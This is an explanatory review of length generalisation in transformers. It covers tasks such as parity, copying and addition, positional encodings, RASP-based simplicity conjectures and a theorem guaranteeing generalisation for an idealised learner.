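# Length generalisation in transformers: what theory predicts, and what it says about other distribution shifts

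## Length generalisation, transformers and the tasks used to study them

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. Transformers do this on some tasks but not others.

The majority task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has at least as many 1s as 0s, and the parity task is to decide whether the number of 1s is even. Each can be programmed in one line of code. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. The models trained on majority still worked in the longest range, but those trained on parity did not.

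Failure on parity is not always a failure of length generalisation, because some transformers do not learn the task even at the training length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gave small transformers 65,536 training examples of 8-bit parity, although only 256 such strings exist. Accuracy on the training examples themselves stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did find a failure of length generalisation. It took language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained them further on bit strings of length 10 to 21. Whatever their size, the models were almost perfect at those lengths and got rapidly worse beyond them.

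### Why short examples cannot settle long ones

Length generalisation is a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing correctly on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) defines the general case using two distributions. The learner gets m examples from the first and is scored by its expected error on a fresh example from the second. For length generalisation, the first distribution contains only short strings and the second contains longer ones.

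Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, use a stricter definition that requires zero error at every length. They also point out that length generalisation violates an assumption of most older work on distribution shift, that any test input could also have appeared in training, only more or less often. A string of 51 symbols has probability zero under a training distribution that stops at 50, so no reweighting of the training examples can make up for its absence.

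In other respects length is an unusually clean shift. With parity, the rule stays the same as strings get longer, and anyone can compute the right answer for a string of any length. The broader label "out-of-distribution" does not identify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning it could be the starting state, the observations, the environment's dynamics or the reward.

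Length generalisation is difficult because the training data do not determine the rule. Suppose one rule computes parity, and a second does the same for strings of up to 50 symbols but answers "even" for anything longer. The two rules agree on all 2⁵¹ − 1 strings up to length 50 (about 2.25 quadrillion), so both would fit a training set that contained every one of them, correctly labelled. Yet the second rule is wrong on half the strings of length 51. More examples of the same lengths would not help, which is why *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats the number of training strings and their length as having separate effects.

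Abbe and colleagues give the same point an algebraic form. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, and the first bit, x₁, is always +1 in training, then the true function f(x) and f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x) are identical on the training data for any Δ, because 1 − x₁ is zero. The training data therefore don't determine the function's values on the unseen inputs, where x₁ is −1.

When two rules both fit the training data, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The architecture, starting weights and training settings all contribute to this bias. Anil and colleagues showed the effect of training settings by training one model on one parity dataset several times, changing only the learning rate and batch size. The runs ended with roughly the same loss at the training lengths but very different accuracy on longer strings. Earlier research had found that performance on familiar data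 predicts performance on shifted data in many tasks, but this did not hold for parity in their experiments.

A bias towards simple rules is one possible solution. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) describes a learner that receives every labelled string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. As that length grows, the learner eventually reaches the true rule for any class of rules that a computer can list, a result that goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967. Gold's result gives no bound on the length needed, and real training does not search through a list of rules. The short-program conjecture of 2023 proposes a notion of simplicity suited to transformers.

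Length can mean several things. Most experiments count tokens, but Anil and colleagues also tested parity with every string fixed at 30 bits. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and about chance outside it. For parity on a transformer, the length that matters may therefore be the number of ones.

### The parts of a transformer

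A transformer works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words and in these tasks are usually single symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The transformers discussed here are mostly causal, meaning that position i can use information only from positions 1 to i.

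An attention head multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j). The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The head's output at position i is the weighted average w(i, 1)v(1) + … + w(i, i)v(i). A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs to the vector already at that position. The number of layers does not depend on the input, so 150 tokens pass through as many layers as 5 do.

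Attention is well suited to majority. If all scores are equal, each weight at position i is 1/i. If the value is 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, the head returns the fraction of 1s so far, which a feed-forward network can compare with one half. This construction is the same at every length. The average is harder to use for parity, because changing one 0 to a 1 reverses the answer but moves the average only slightly. In a string of 50 symbols, going from 25 ones to 26 moves it from 0.50 to 0.52, and in a string of 150, one extra 1 moves it by less than 0.007.

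An average ignores order, so most transformers add a positional encoding, which gives the network information about each token's position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares all four schemes that recur in this literature.

NoPE (no positional encoding) adds nothing. Some trace of order survives even so, because in a causal transformer later positions average over more tokens.

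Absolute positional encoding (APE) gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's vector. If these vectors are learned, a position that never occurred in training has no usable vector. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by providing enough position vectors for the longest test inputs and starting each training input at a random offset. The vector for position 140 therefore got some training even though no training input was longer than 50.

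RoPE (rotary positional encoding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their positions only through the distance between them.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from each attention score, so that distant tokens count for less. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) gives the penalty as r|i − j|, where i and j are the positions of the two tokens and r is a positive constant.

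### The recurring tasks

The same few tasks turn up in nearly every paper, with small variations.

| Task | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Are there at least as many 1s as 0s? | 1 0 1 1 0 → yes |
| Parity | Is the number of 1s even? | 1 0 0 1 1 → no |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | Reproduce a string in which each token occurs once | d a c b → d a c b |
| Copying, repeated tokens | Reproduce any string | a b a c → a b a c |
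| Addition | Add two numbers digit by digit | 4 7 5 + 2 8 6 → 7 6 1 |
| Dyck | Does every bracket close in the right order? | ( ) → yes |
| Flip-flop | Recall the last value written | w 0 i 1 i 0 r → 0 |
| Induction | Find the last token's most recent earlier occurrence and return what followed it | c a d b a → d |

Huang and colleagues note that induction is enough to copy a string in which no token repeats. When copying "d a c b", for example, a model that has just written "a" can find "a" in the original and write the token that follows it. Induction is not enough for "a b a c", because "a" has two successors in the original and the model needs some other way to keep its place.

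Versions of Dyck differ in the number of bracket types, and some experiments also cap the nesting depth. Dyck-1 has one type, so a running count of open brackets is enough. Counting is not enough for Dyck-2, which has round and square brackets, because "( [ ) ]" has the right counts but is invalid. Experimenters tend to avoid the yes-or-no question in the table because it is hard to construct invalid strings that a model cannot reject by some shortcut. Altabaa and colleagues instead have the model list, after each bracket, every symbol that could legally come next, and they mark the whole string wrong if any list is wrong. Guessing scores close to zero under that rule but about 50% on parity, so raw accuracies on different tasks are not comparable.

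Addition is hard because of the carry: in 9999 + 1 the last digits change the first digit of the answer.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced flip-flop. The letters stand for write, ignore and read. Each write or ignore comes with a bit, and a read must return the bit after the latest write. In the original experiments, training and test strings were all 512 symbols long, but the share of "ignore" instructions changed from 80% in training to 98% or 10% in the tests. Flip-flop is therefore useful for relating length generalisation to other kinds of distribution shift.

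### Expressivity, learnability and TC0

Expressivity is whether some setting of the weights solves a task, even if training doesn't find it. Learnability is whether a stated learning procedure finds a solution from data.

*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs a three-layer transformer that computes parity correctly on strings of every length, with weights and a positional encoding that do not change with the length. So transformers can express a solution, and the training runs that failed on 8-bit strings failed to find one. Altabaa and colleagues accordingly suspect that optimisation caused the failure in their own parity result. Several theories of expressivity had also predicted failure there, though probably for the wrong reason.

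Flip-flop shows the same gap in a milder form. Two layers are enough to represent the task, but Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers still made scattered errors on the shifted tests, while an older recurrent network made none.

Whether a transformer can express a task can depend on details such as whether the input begins with a special start token. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) shows that a causal transformer with no positional encoding cannot compute parity. If a string contains only 1s, all its vectors are identical, so averaging them gives the same result at any length, and the model's output for three 1s must match its output for two, even though their parities differ. This argument no longer applies when a start token is added. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that, with such a token,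 the first layer can compute each token's absolute position.

The standard upper bound on what transformers can compute is TC0, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Each gate may test whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. These circuits can simulate a single forward pass of a transformer if the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

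This ceiling is too high to be much use for predicting length generalisation. All the tasks that Huang and colleagues tested lie inside TC0, including those on which transformers failed to generalise. The assumption about precision also matters, because with a fixed number of bits, softmax transformers drop into a weaker class called AC0, which contains neither majority nor parity. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the next class up, and *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still lists the question as open. A claim that a transformer cannot solve a given NC1 task in one pass therefore usually rests on an unproved assumption.

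### Proof, experiment and observation

Evidence about length generalisation comes from mathematical proofs, from controlled experiments on small models, and from observation of large pretrained ones.

Only a proof can cover every length at once, but it holds only under its assumptions. The central theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns an idealised learner that matches the target on every input up to half its context window while keeping a particular measure of complexity close to the minimum. The theorem does not cover learning from a sample of inputs or by gradient descent, both of which are part of ordinary training, and it does not give the training length at which its guarantee begins. Proofs that a task is inexpressible apply more widely, since no training method can find weights that do not exist, but they too hold only for the model of a transformer they assume.

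In a controlled experiment, researchers know exactly which lengths the model was trained on and can change one thing at a time. However, they can only test up to a finite length, 150 or 256 symbols in the studies above, and the result depends on how they define success. Altabaa and colleagues trained each task in 27 configurations with five random seeds, and counted it as solved if any single model stayed above 90% at every tested size. Dyck-1 with unlimited depth passed because one seed in one configuration did. This is good evidence that training can find a general solution, but rather poor evidence that it usually will. Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked at lengths up to 100, so only their 101–150 range tests lengths that had no part in the choice. Failures are also ambiguous, because the solution may not exist, training may have missed it, or training may have found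 a different rule that fits the short strings just as well.

In practice, people use pretrained models, but outsiders rarely know what lengths the training data contained, so they usually can't check whether an input is longer than any seen in training. When Altabaa and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in five such models, none could do the majority task reliably at 128 symbols, although the researchers' small transformers had learned that task easily. With reasoning on, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, solved most of the task settings at that size. The large models differ from the small ones in tokenisation, training data and fine-tuning, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

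## The conjecture that short programs predict generalisation

Anyone who claims that transformers favour simple rules needs a measure of simplicity that suits transformers. A good measure would count the steps that a transformer can carry out, rather than lines of ordinary code. Parity takes one line of Python, yet transformers do badly at it. Ordinary programs rely on loops over the input, for which a fixed stack of layers has no direct equivalent. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) supplied a set of steps that transformers can carry out, as a small programming language called RASP.

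### RASP

A RASP program transforms sequences that all have the same length as the input. Operations that act on each position separately, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to the feed-forward network. A program moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head.

Select compares a list of keys with a list of queries and records which pairs meet a condition. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", it produces this grid:

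| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | yes | no | no |
| Query 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Query 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Aggregate then averages the values in the "yes" columns of each row. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 10, 15, 20. An attention head does the same when the selected pairs all have the same high score and all other pairs have strongly negative scores. For query 2, the softmax weights are then almost exactly ½, ½ and 0, so the weighted average is 15.

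Another operation, selector_width, counts the selected positions in each row (here 1, 2 and 3). Attention produces averages rather than counts, but a transformer can recover the count by using a start token. If a head attends equally to the start token and each of the c selected positions, the start token's weight is 1/(c + 1), and a feed-forward network can compute c from that weight.

Each step of a RASP program corresponds to part of a transformer, so the program shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of these sizes on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best run scored above 99.5%. For reversing a string, removing one of the two layers cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, the same change barely reduced accuracy (to 99.0%), apparently because the network had found a method that needs fewer layers when the alphabet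 is small. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the size needed, and a smaller network is sometimes enough. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

### RASP-L and its ban on index arithmetic

RASP is too permissive to predict length generalisation. A RASP program can compute parity in two steps, by counting the 1s with selector_width and then taking the remainder after division by 2 at each position. A forecast based on short RASP programs would therefore wrongly predict that transformers generalise to longer inputs on parity.

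In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore used a restricted version of RASP called RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Its programs are causal, and ordinary values are 8-bit integers, so any function of one value is a table with 256 entries that a network can memorise. Unlike RASP, RASP-L also allows aggregate to return the largest or smallest selected value instead of the average.

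The most important restriction is that a program may compare two indices (positions in the input), or move to the next or previous one, but may not add, subtract, multiply or divide them. The paper's example of a forbidden operation is halving an index, which a program might do to find the middle of its input. A transformer can represent halving at any one length with suitable positional vectors. But vectors learned for 20 positions don't extend naturally to 50, and the short inputs give no information about what the later vectors should be. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the usual training set-up and don't claim it is a fundamental limit of transformers.

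The same restrictions apply to counts from selector_width, because a program could otherwise recover each position's index as an ordinary number by counting all the earlier positions. This rules out the two-step method for parity, since a program can still count the 1s but can't take the remainder.

### The three conditions

According to the conjecture, a causal transformer trained until it is nearly perfect at the training lengths is likely to length-generalise if the task meets three conditions, which the paper calls realisability, simplicity and diversity.

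Realisability means that a single transformer with fixed weights can give the correct next token at every input length. It excludes tasks that need too much computation. A transformer does roughly n² work on n tokens, so no fixed-size transformer can handle a task whose next token takes n³ steps to compute.

Simplicity means that the solution can be written in RASP-L, preferably as a short program. This excludes solutions that depend on index arithmetic or on a loop whose length grows with the input. Any RASP-L program can be implemented as a transformer, so a task that meets this condition is also realisable.

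The diversity condition requires that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on the training distribution but disagrees elsewhere. In one of the paper's tasks, the model receives two numbers and counts from one to the other. When every training sequence had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, presumably because a program that stops after a fixed number of tokens fits such data perfectly.

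The idea behind the conditions is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training set. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism but do not commit to it. Their conjecture is about behaviour, so it could hold even if the trained weights looked nothing like a compiled program. In a side test on 20-bit strings, RASP-L length was a better predictor of what a transformer learned than polynomial degree, an older measure of simplicity.

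### A program that copies distinct tokens

The program for copying "d a c b" shows how little RASP-L needs when no token repeats. The input is a start marker, the string, an end marker and a second start marker. The program computes one token at a time, appends it to the sequence and runs again. After it has written the first "d", the sequence looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
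|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | d | a | c | b | end | start | d |
| Preceding token | none | start | d | a | c | b | end | start |

1. Each position fetches the token before it, which gives the bottom row. This is a select on "index equals my index minus one", and RASP-L permits it.
2. The last position, which holds "d", searches the bottom row for "d" and takes the smallest matching position, 2.
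3. It fetches the token at position 2, which is "a", and the program appends it.

On the next run the last token is "a", the match is at position 3, and the program writes "c". It continues to "b" and then the end marker, where it stops. Each step is one select and one aggregate, and no step uses the length of the string, so the same program copies 5 distinct tokens or 50.

Given "a b a c", the program copies the first three tokens correctly. To choose the fourth, it searches for tokens that follow an "a" and finds three, the "b" and "c" in the original string and the "b" in the copy so far. It takes the earliest and writes "b" instead of "c". It then alternates between "a" and "b" forever and never reaches the end marker.

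Matching the last two tokens instead of one would let the program copy this string correctly, since "b a" occurs only once in it. But matching any fixed number k of tokens fails on some longer strings. With two symbols there are 2ᵏ different blocks of length k, so for k = 4 every string of 20 or more symbols contains some block twice. If different tokens follow the two occurrences, the program can copy the wrong one. A method that works for all strings uses positions to find the next token. If the string has n tokens and the last token written is at position i, the next one to copy is at position i − n − 1. Computing this requires subtracting one index from another, which RASP-L doesn't allow.

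### The experiments of 2023

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with two to six layers and learned absolute positional encodings. They drew training lengths evenly from 1 up to a maximum and placed examples at random offsets. An output counted as correct only if every token was right. Most results are medians over 20 runs.

| Task | RASP-L program | Longest training input | Test input | Result |
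|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | short | 60 | up to 150 | near perfect |
| Find the most frequent symbol | short | 10 | 60 | median 50% |
| Copy, distinct tokens | short | 40 | 50 | perfect |
| Sort | short | 35 | 50 | strong |
| Copy, two symbols | none found | all tried | 50 | failure |
| Addition | none found | all tried | 5 or more longer | no better than chance |
| Parity | none found | all tried | 5 or more longer | no better than chance |
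| Addition with index hints, longest carries | long | all tried | 50 | failure |
| The same, answer reversed | shorter | over 40 | 50 | most runs perfect |
| Parity with index hints and scratchpad | short | 40 | 50 | all runs perfect |

The 50% score for the most frequent symbol is well above the 20% or so that guessing would achieve, since each string contained five different symbols. On the counting task, the researchers also gave the models random number sequences unlike anything in training. The models still almost always answered with the previous number plus one, and most of their errors came from stopping too early. This fits the idea that they had learned the general rule.

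The upper seven rows are weaker evidence for the conjecture than the reformatted tasks. Earlier papers had already reported that transformers fail to generalise on addition and parity, so a theory devised in 2023 was almost certain to account for those cases. Some of the extrapolation was also modest, such as copying 50 tokens after training on 40. For the reformatted tasks, the researchers used the conjecture to choose a change and then checked whether it improved generalisation.

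Index hints are extra tokens that label each digit, so that 54 + 37 becomes "a5 b4 + a3 b7". To add the digits labelled b, a model only has to find the other b, the same kind of search as in the copy program. Without hints, it would have to calculate the matching digit's position.

Hints alone were enough for sums of random numbers, which seldom have long chains of carries, but not for sums like 381 + 619 = 1000, where the first digit of the answer depends on a carry from the last column. Writing the answer backwards removes this difficulty, because the model can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. That column passes on a carry if its two digits add up to more than 9, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the answer digit below them is 0. The RASP-L program for the usual order is much longer, because it has to trace whole chains of carries at once.

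For parity, Zhou and colleagues used a scratchpad, meaning intermediate tokens that the model writes before its answer. The model writes "+" for even, then the label of the first 1 in the string followed by "−", then the label of the next 1 followed by "+", and so on. The text then contains the running answer, and each new sign is the opposite of the last. This replaces a loop of n steps with n separate predictions, each of which a short program can make. It is a different task from one-pass parity, so the result does not show that a transformer can learn the original.

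Scratchpads did not always help. Another parity scratchpad, in which the model first wrote the sum of the bits modulo 10, made training easier but gave no significant generalisation. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that required sorting made the final answers worse than having no scratchpad. The conjecture predicts this, since the intermediate steps need a more complicated program than the answer does, whereas the view that scratchpads help would have predicted an improvement.

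### What the conjecture left open

The diversity condition makes the conjecture hard to falsify. If a model fails on a task that has a short program, a defender can always reply that an even shorter program fitted the training data. Zhou and colleagues concede that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how much diversity is enough. They also can't predict how far generalisation will extend. The condition was useful for addition in the usual order. When they ensured the training data contained carry chains of every length, models generalised even to the hardest sums, though a failure would not have refuted the conjecture.

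The conjecture also had no fixed measure of "short". A line of RASP-L can call another program, so the copy program is one line long if the library includes induction and several lines if it doesn't. Addition in the usual order has a program of a few dozen lines, and the conjecture doesn't specify whether that is short.

RASP-L lacked a full formal definition. Zhou and colleagues forbid comparing counts from two separate uses of selector_width, yet their program for finding the more frequent of two symbols compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s. Without a full definition, nobody could prove that a task has no RASP-L program. "None found" in the table therefore means that the researchers looked for a program and did not find one, though one may exist.

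Huang and colleagues closed much of this last gap in 2024 by replacing RASP-L with a precisely defined relative, C-RASP. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, and it can add, subtract and compare these counts. Local relations also let it look back a fixed number of places, and periodic relations let it use the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises on every task with a C-RASP program that uses only periodic and local positional relations. They also proved that parity has no such program, and that their guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers.

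Researchers still had to find proofs of this kind one task at a time. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a general procedure for regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The procedure decides in polynomial time whether a language has a C-RASP program with no positional relations. Intuition is a poor substitute for it. For example, strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but transformers length-generalise far better on one of these languages than on the other. The procedure does not cover copying and addition, because they are not regular.

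What counts as short is only partly settled. Chen and colleagues define a numerical measure of complexity for one class of C-RASP programs, based on the number of attention heads and the size of the coefficients. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes software that searches for C-RASP programs by trial and error and then tries to shrink them. Here too, a failed search doesn't prove that no program exists.

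Any such measure also depends on the language in which the programs are written. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for one family of lookup tasks, indexed by a number m, a single attention head of width proportional to m is enough, but every C-RASP program without positional relations has size at least on the order of 2ᵐ/m. Such a program can only count, whereas an attention head can compare tokens directly, as RASP's select does. The measure depends on the architecture as well. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets a transformer apply the same layers repeatedly. The matching language lets a program repeat a RASP-L step, and parity, addition and copying all have programs in it. The looped models generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines.

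A more basic objection, which no formal definition can remove, is that a short program shows that a transformer can express a solution but not that it can learn one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) makes this distinction and says that a short RASP program should not be expected to guarantee easy learning. The evidence that trained networks contain such programs is recent and comes from small models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports extracting simple programs from transformers that length-generalise, and failing to extract them from those that don't.

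## A theorem guaranteeing generalisation from long enough training inputs

Huang and colleagues proved that if a transformer can express a solution to a task using positions only in certain restricted ways, one idealised learner will learn transformers that generalise to longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough.

Huang and colleagues, who published the theorem at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, call such tasks identifiable in the limit. A learner identifies a rule in the limit if it settles on the right rule after finitely much data, even if it cannot detect when it has done so. The learner in their theorem chooses among transformers, whereas Gold's 1967 learner works through a list of rules.

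### The idealised learner and its penalty

The target is a function f that gives the correct output at every position of every string. For each whole number n, the learner picks a transformer T(n) in two steps:

1. It keeps only those transformers with a context window of n tokens that reproduce f exactly on every input of length up to n/2.
2. From these it picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

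T(100), for example, fits every string of up to 50 symbols. It length-generalises if it is also correct on every string of 51 to 100 symbols. T(101) is chosen afresh rather than by training T(100) further.

The margin of 1/n is there because the penalty ignores the transformer's width, meaning the length of its vectors. Infinitely many transformers can therefore have a penalty below a given value, and none of them need have the lowest. The penalty is the sum of these terms:

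| Term | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Number of layers plus number of heads | The number of attention steps |
| Bits of precision in the weights and attention scores | How finely the network can distinguish numbers |
| Largest rank of any value matrix | How many independent numbers a head can copy from a position |
| Sizes of the matrices and vectors | How strongly one part can affect another |
| Distance term | Attention to far-away positions because of where they are |

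The distance term matters most for length generalisation. With absolute positional encodings, part of every attention score comes from two position vectors alone. Call this part b(d), where d is the distance between the two positions. For each head, the distance term adds up the squares across the whole window:

b(0)² + b(1)² + … + b(n − 1)²

A head that looks at the previous token can have b(1) = 1 and zeros elsewhere, which gives a penalty of 1 in a window of any size. A head with b = 1 at every distance above 10 has a penalty of 89 in a window of 100 and 989 in a window of 1,000. A head can still look far back without adding to the penalty if the tokens themselves determine the score, as when it searches the whole string for the letter "a".

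This term is there because short inputs contain no evidence about long distances. When the learner fits T(100), no two tokens in its training inputs are more than 49 positions apart. A large b(80) would therefore not affect its output on those inputs, but it could disrupt attention on longer ones.

### Why the starting position must not matter

Writing b(d) assumes that only the distance between two positions matters. Huang and colleagues require this of every transformer the learner may choose. An input can start anywhere in the window, and the positional contributions inside the network and its output must be the same wherever the input starts.

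The paper's counterexample shows why correct outputs alone are not enough to guarantee generalisation. In the induction task, a model has to identify the token just before each position. Suppose the window has 100 positions and two heads share this job. Head A attends one token back at positions up to 75, and two tokens back after that. Head B attends two tokens back at positions up to 25, and one token back after that. The next layer uses head A at positions up to 75 and head B after that.

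An input of up to 50 tokens that reaches position 76 starts at position 27 or later, where head B is always right. The transformer is therefore correct on all inputs of up to 50 tokens, wherever they start, but it makes mistakes on inputs that fill the window. The same design works for any window size, and its penalty stays bounded as the window grows, so a bounded penalty alone would not guarantee generalisation. Huang and colleagues suspect that designs of this kind are usually more complex than ones that ignore the starting position, but they have not proved it.

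Ordinary training does not enforce this requirement, but they argue that it probably arises by itself when the training examples start at random offsets. They found approximately the same behaviour at every offset in five small trained transformers and in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

### Limit Transformers

To prove that the learner settles on one algorithm, Huang and colleagues needed a way to tell whether transformers with different window lengths run the same algorithm. They could not compare the weights directly, because T(100) has 100 position vectors and T(1000) has 1,000, and the vectors also have to get longer as the window grows. At a width of 64 with 8 bits per entry, there are only 2⁵¹² possible vectors, so in a window with more positions than that, two positions would have to share a vector.

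They instead compare the transformers using products such as b(d). A transformer's output depends on its weights only through such products, and their number does not depend on the width. They can therefore describe a sequence of ever wider transformers with a single object of fixed width, which they call a Limit Transformer.

A Limit Transformer is a theoretical device for proving things about ordinary transformers, and nobody trains or runs one. It has an infinite context window and stores its weights at fixed precision. It differs from an ordinary transformer mainly in adding a function φ(j, i) to each attention score, where j and i are the two positions. If φ is 1 when j = i − 1 and 0 otherwise, it raises the previous token's score at every position, however long the input. Position vectors of a fixed width cannot reproduce this function exactly over infinitely many positions.

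The theorem concerns Limit Transformers that meet two conditions:

- **Local:** φ depends only on the distance between the two positions, and it is zero beyond some fixed distance τ.
- **Periodic:** the position vectors repeat after some fixed number of positions Δ. With Δ = 2, the network can tell odd positions from even ones, but it cannot tell position 4 from position 6.

Both conditions come from the penalty. The distance term leads to the local condition because it keeps growing if position-based attention continues over ever longer distances. But positional information can also reach a later layer through a value matrix, and the distance term does not include this route.

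The limit on rank produces the periodic condition. A low-rank value matrix passes only a few independent numbers about each position to later layers. Because these numbers have bounded size and fixed precision, they can form only a limited number of distinct combinations, so two positions some distance Δ apart must have the same combination. Since only relative distance matters, the whole pattern then repeats every Δ positions.

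When both conditions hold, all the positional information in the Limit Transformer fits in a finite list of Δ position vectors and, for each head, the values of φ at distances 0 to τ.

### The theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

1. Some periodic and local Limit Transformer computes f at every length.
2. The penalties of T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on stay below a fixed bound, and there is a number N₀ such that for every n above N₀, T(n) is correct on all inputs of length up to n.

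The step from 1 to 2 guarantees length generalisation. It applies to every task with a C-RASP program that uses only periodic and local relations, because each such program has a matching Limit Transformer. Conversely, 2 implies 1, so if the learner succeeds while its penalty stays bounded, a periodic and local Limit Transformer for the task must exist.

The same equivalence holds for transformers with no positional encoding, provided that the position vectors and φ are all zero, which makes the Limit Transformer an ordinary transformer. In another version of the theorem, if the penalties stay bounded, a task is in the class exactly when the learner makes finitely many mistakes in total across all n.

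### Why the theorem holds

A toy learner with four rules shows the main idea. The correct answer is "yes" if ten times the number of 1s is at least nine times the number of 0s. The rules below are in order of increasing penalty.

| Rule | Shortest string it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0 (length 1) |
| Yes if the last symbol is 1 | 1 0 (length 2) |
| Yes if there are at least as many 1s as 0s | nine 1s and ten 0s (length 19) |
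| The correct rule | none |

The toy learner picks the simplest rule that is right on every string of length up to n/2. This is the majority rule for n = 4 to 37 and the correct rule from n = 38 onwards, so N₀ is 37.

The learner has no way to detect when it has passed this threshold. From n = 4 to n = 18, the majority rule is right on every string up to length n, so the learner appears to length-generalise. It then fails from n = 19 to n = 37, and succeeds from n = 38 onwards. Successfully doubling the length a few times therefore doesn't prove that the learner has found the correct rule.

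If a finite set of rules includes the correct one, a threshold training length always exists, because every wrong rule has a shortest string that it gets wrong. The hard part of the proof is showing that the infinitely many transformers the learner produces also reduce to a finite set of algorithms.

Huang and colleagues begin by bounding the penalty of T(n). They use the Limit Transformer for f to construct an ordinary transformer for every window size n. This transformer's width grows in proportion to n, because each position gets its own coordinate. But the penalty does not count width, and it stays below a bound that does not depend on n. The learner chooses T(n) to have nearly the lowest penalty, so the penalty of T(n) must stay bounded too.

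They then translate each T(n) into a Limit Transformer. The bounded penalty limits the width of these Limit Transformers and the size and precision of their weights, which leaves finitely many possible settings. But there could still be infinitely many different functions φ. Suppose every T(n) correctly attends one token back, but also has b(n − 1) = 1 at the far end of its window. This error adds 1 to the penalty at every n, so the penalty stays bounded. Yet T(100), T(101) and so on would all be different algorithms, each with an error that doesn't show up on its training inputs because it is too far away.

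The search for nearly the lowest penalty rules this out. If we cut T(1000)'s window down to 100, the resulting transformer still fits f on all inputs up to length 50 but no longer contains the error at distance 999, so its penalty is at least 1 lower than that of the faulty T(100). The learner has to come within 1/100 of the lowest penalty, so it would not have picked the faulty T(100). Smaller errors add less to the penalty, but at fixed precision any nonzero error adds at least some minimum amount, and 1/n eventually falls below that minimum.

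Only finitely many algorithms remain. Any algorithm the learner picks infinitely often must agree with f at every length, because it fits f up to n/2 for ever larger n. The learner picks each of the others only finitely often, and N₀ is the last n at which it picks any of them.

This argument depends on the penalty on precision. If the toy example used k + 1 and k instead of 10 and 9, the majority rule would make its first mistake at length 2k + 1, which is 1,999 for k = 999. With arbitrary real weights, a one-layer transformer could express uncountably many rules of this type, and no finite length would be enough to tell them all apart.

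### The missing threshold

The theorem does not give N₀, which depends on the task. Huang and colleagues describe finding a practical upper bound on it as an open problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a bound is computable for C-RASP. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) estimates the training length needed for transformers with one or two layers.

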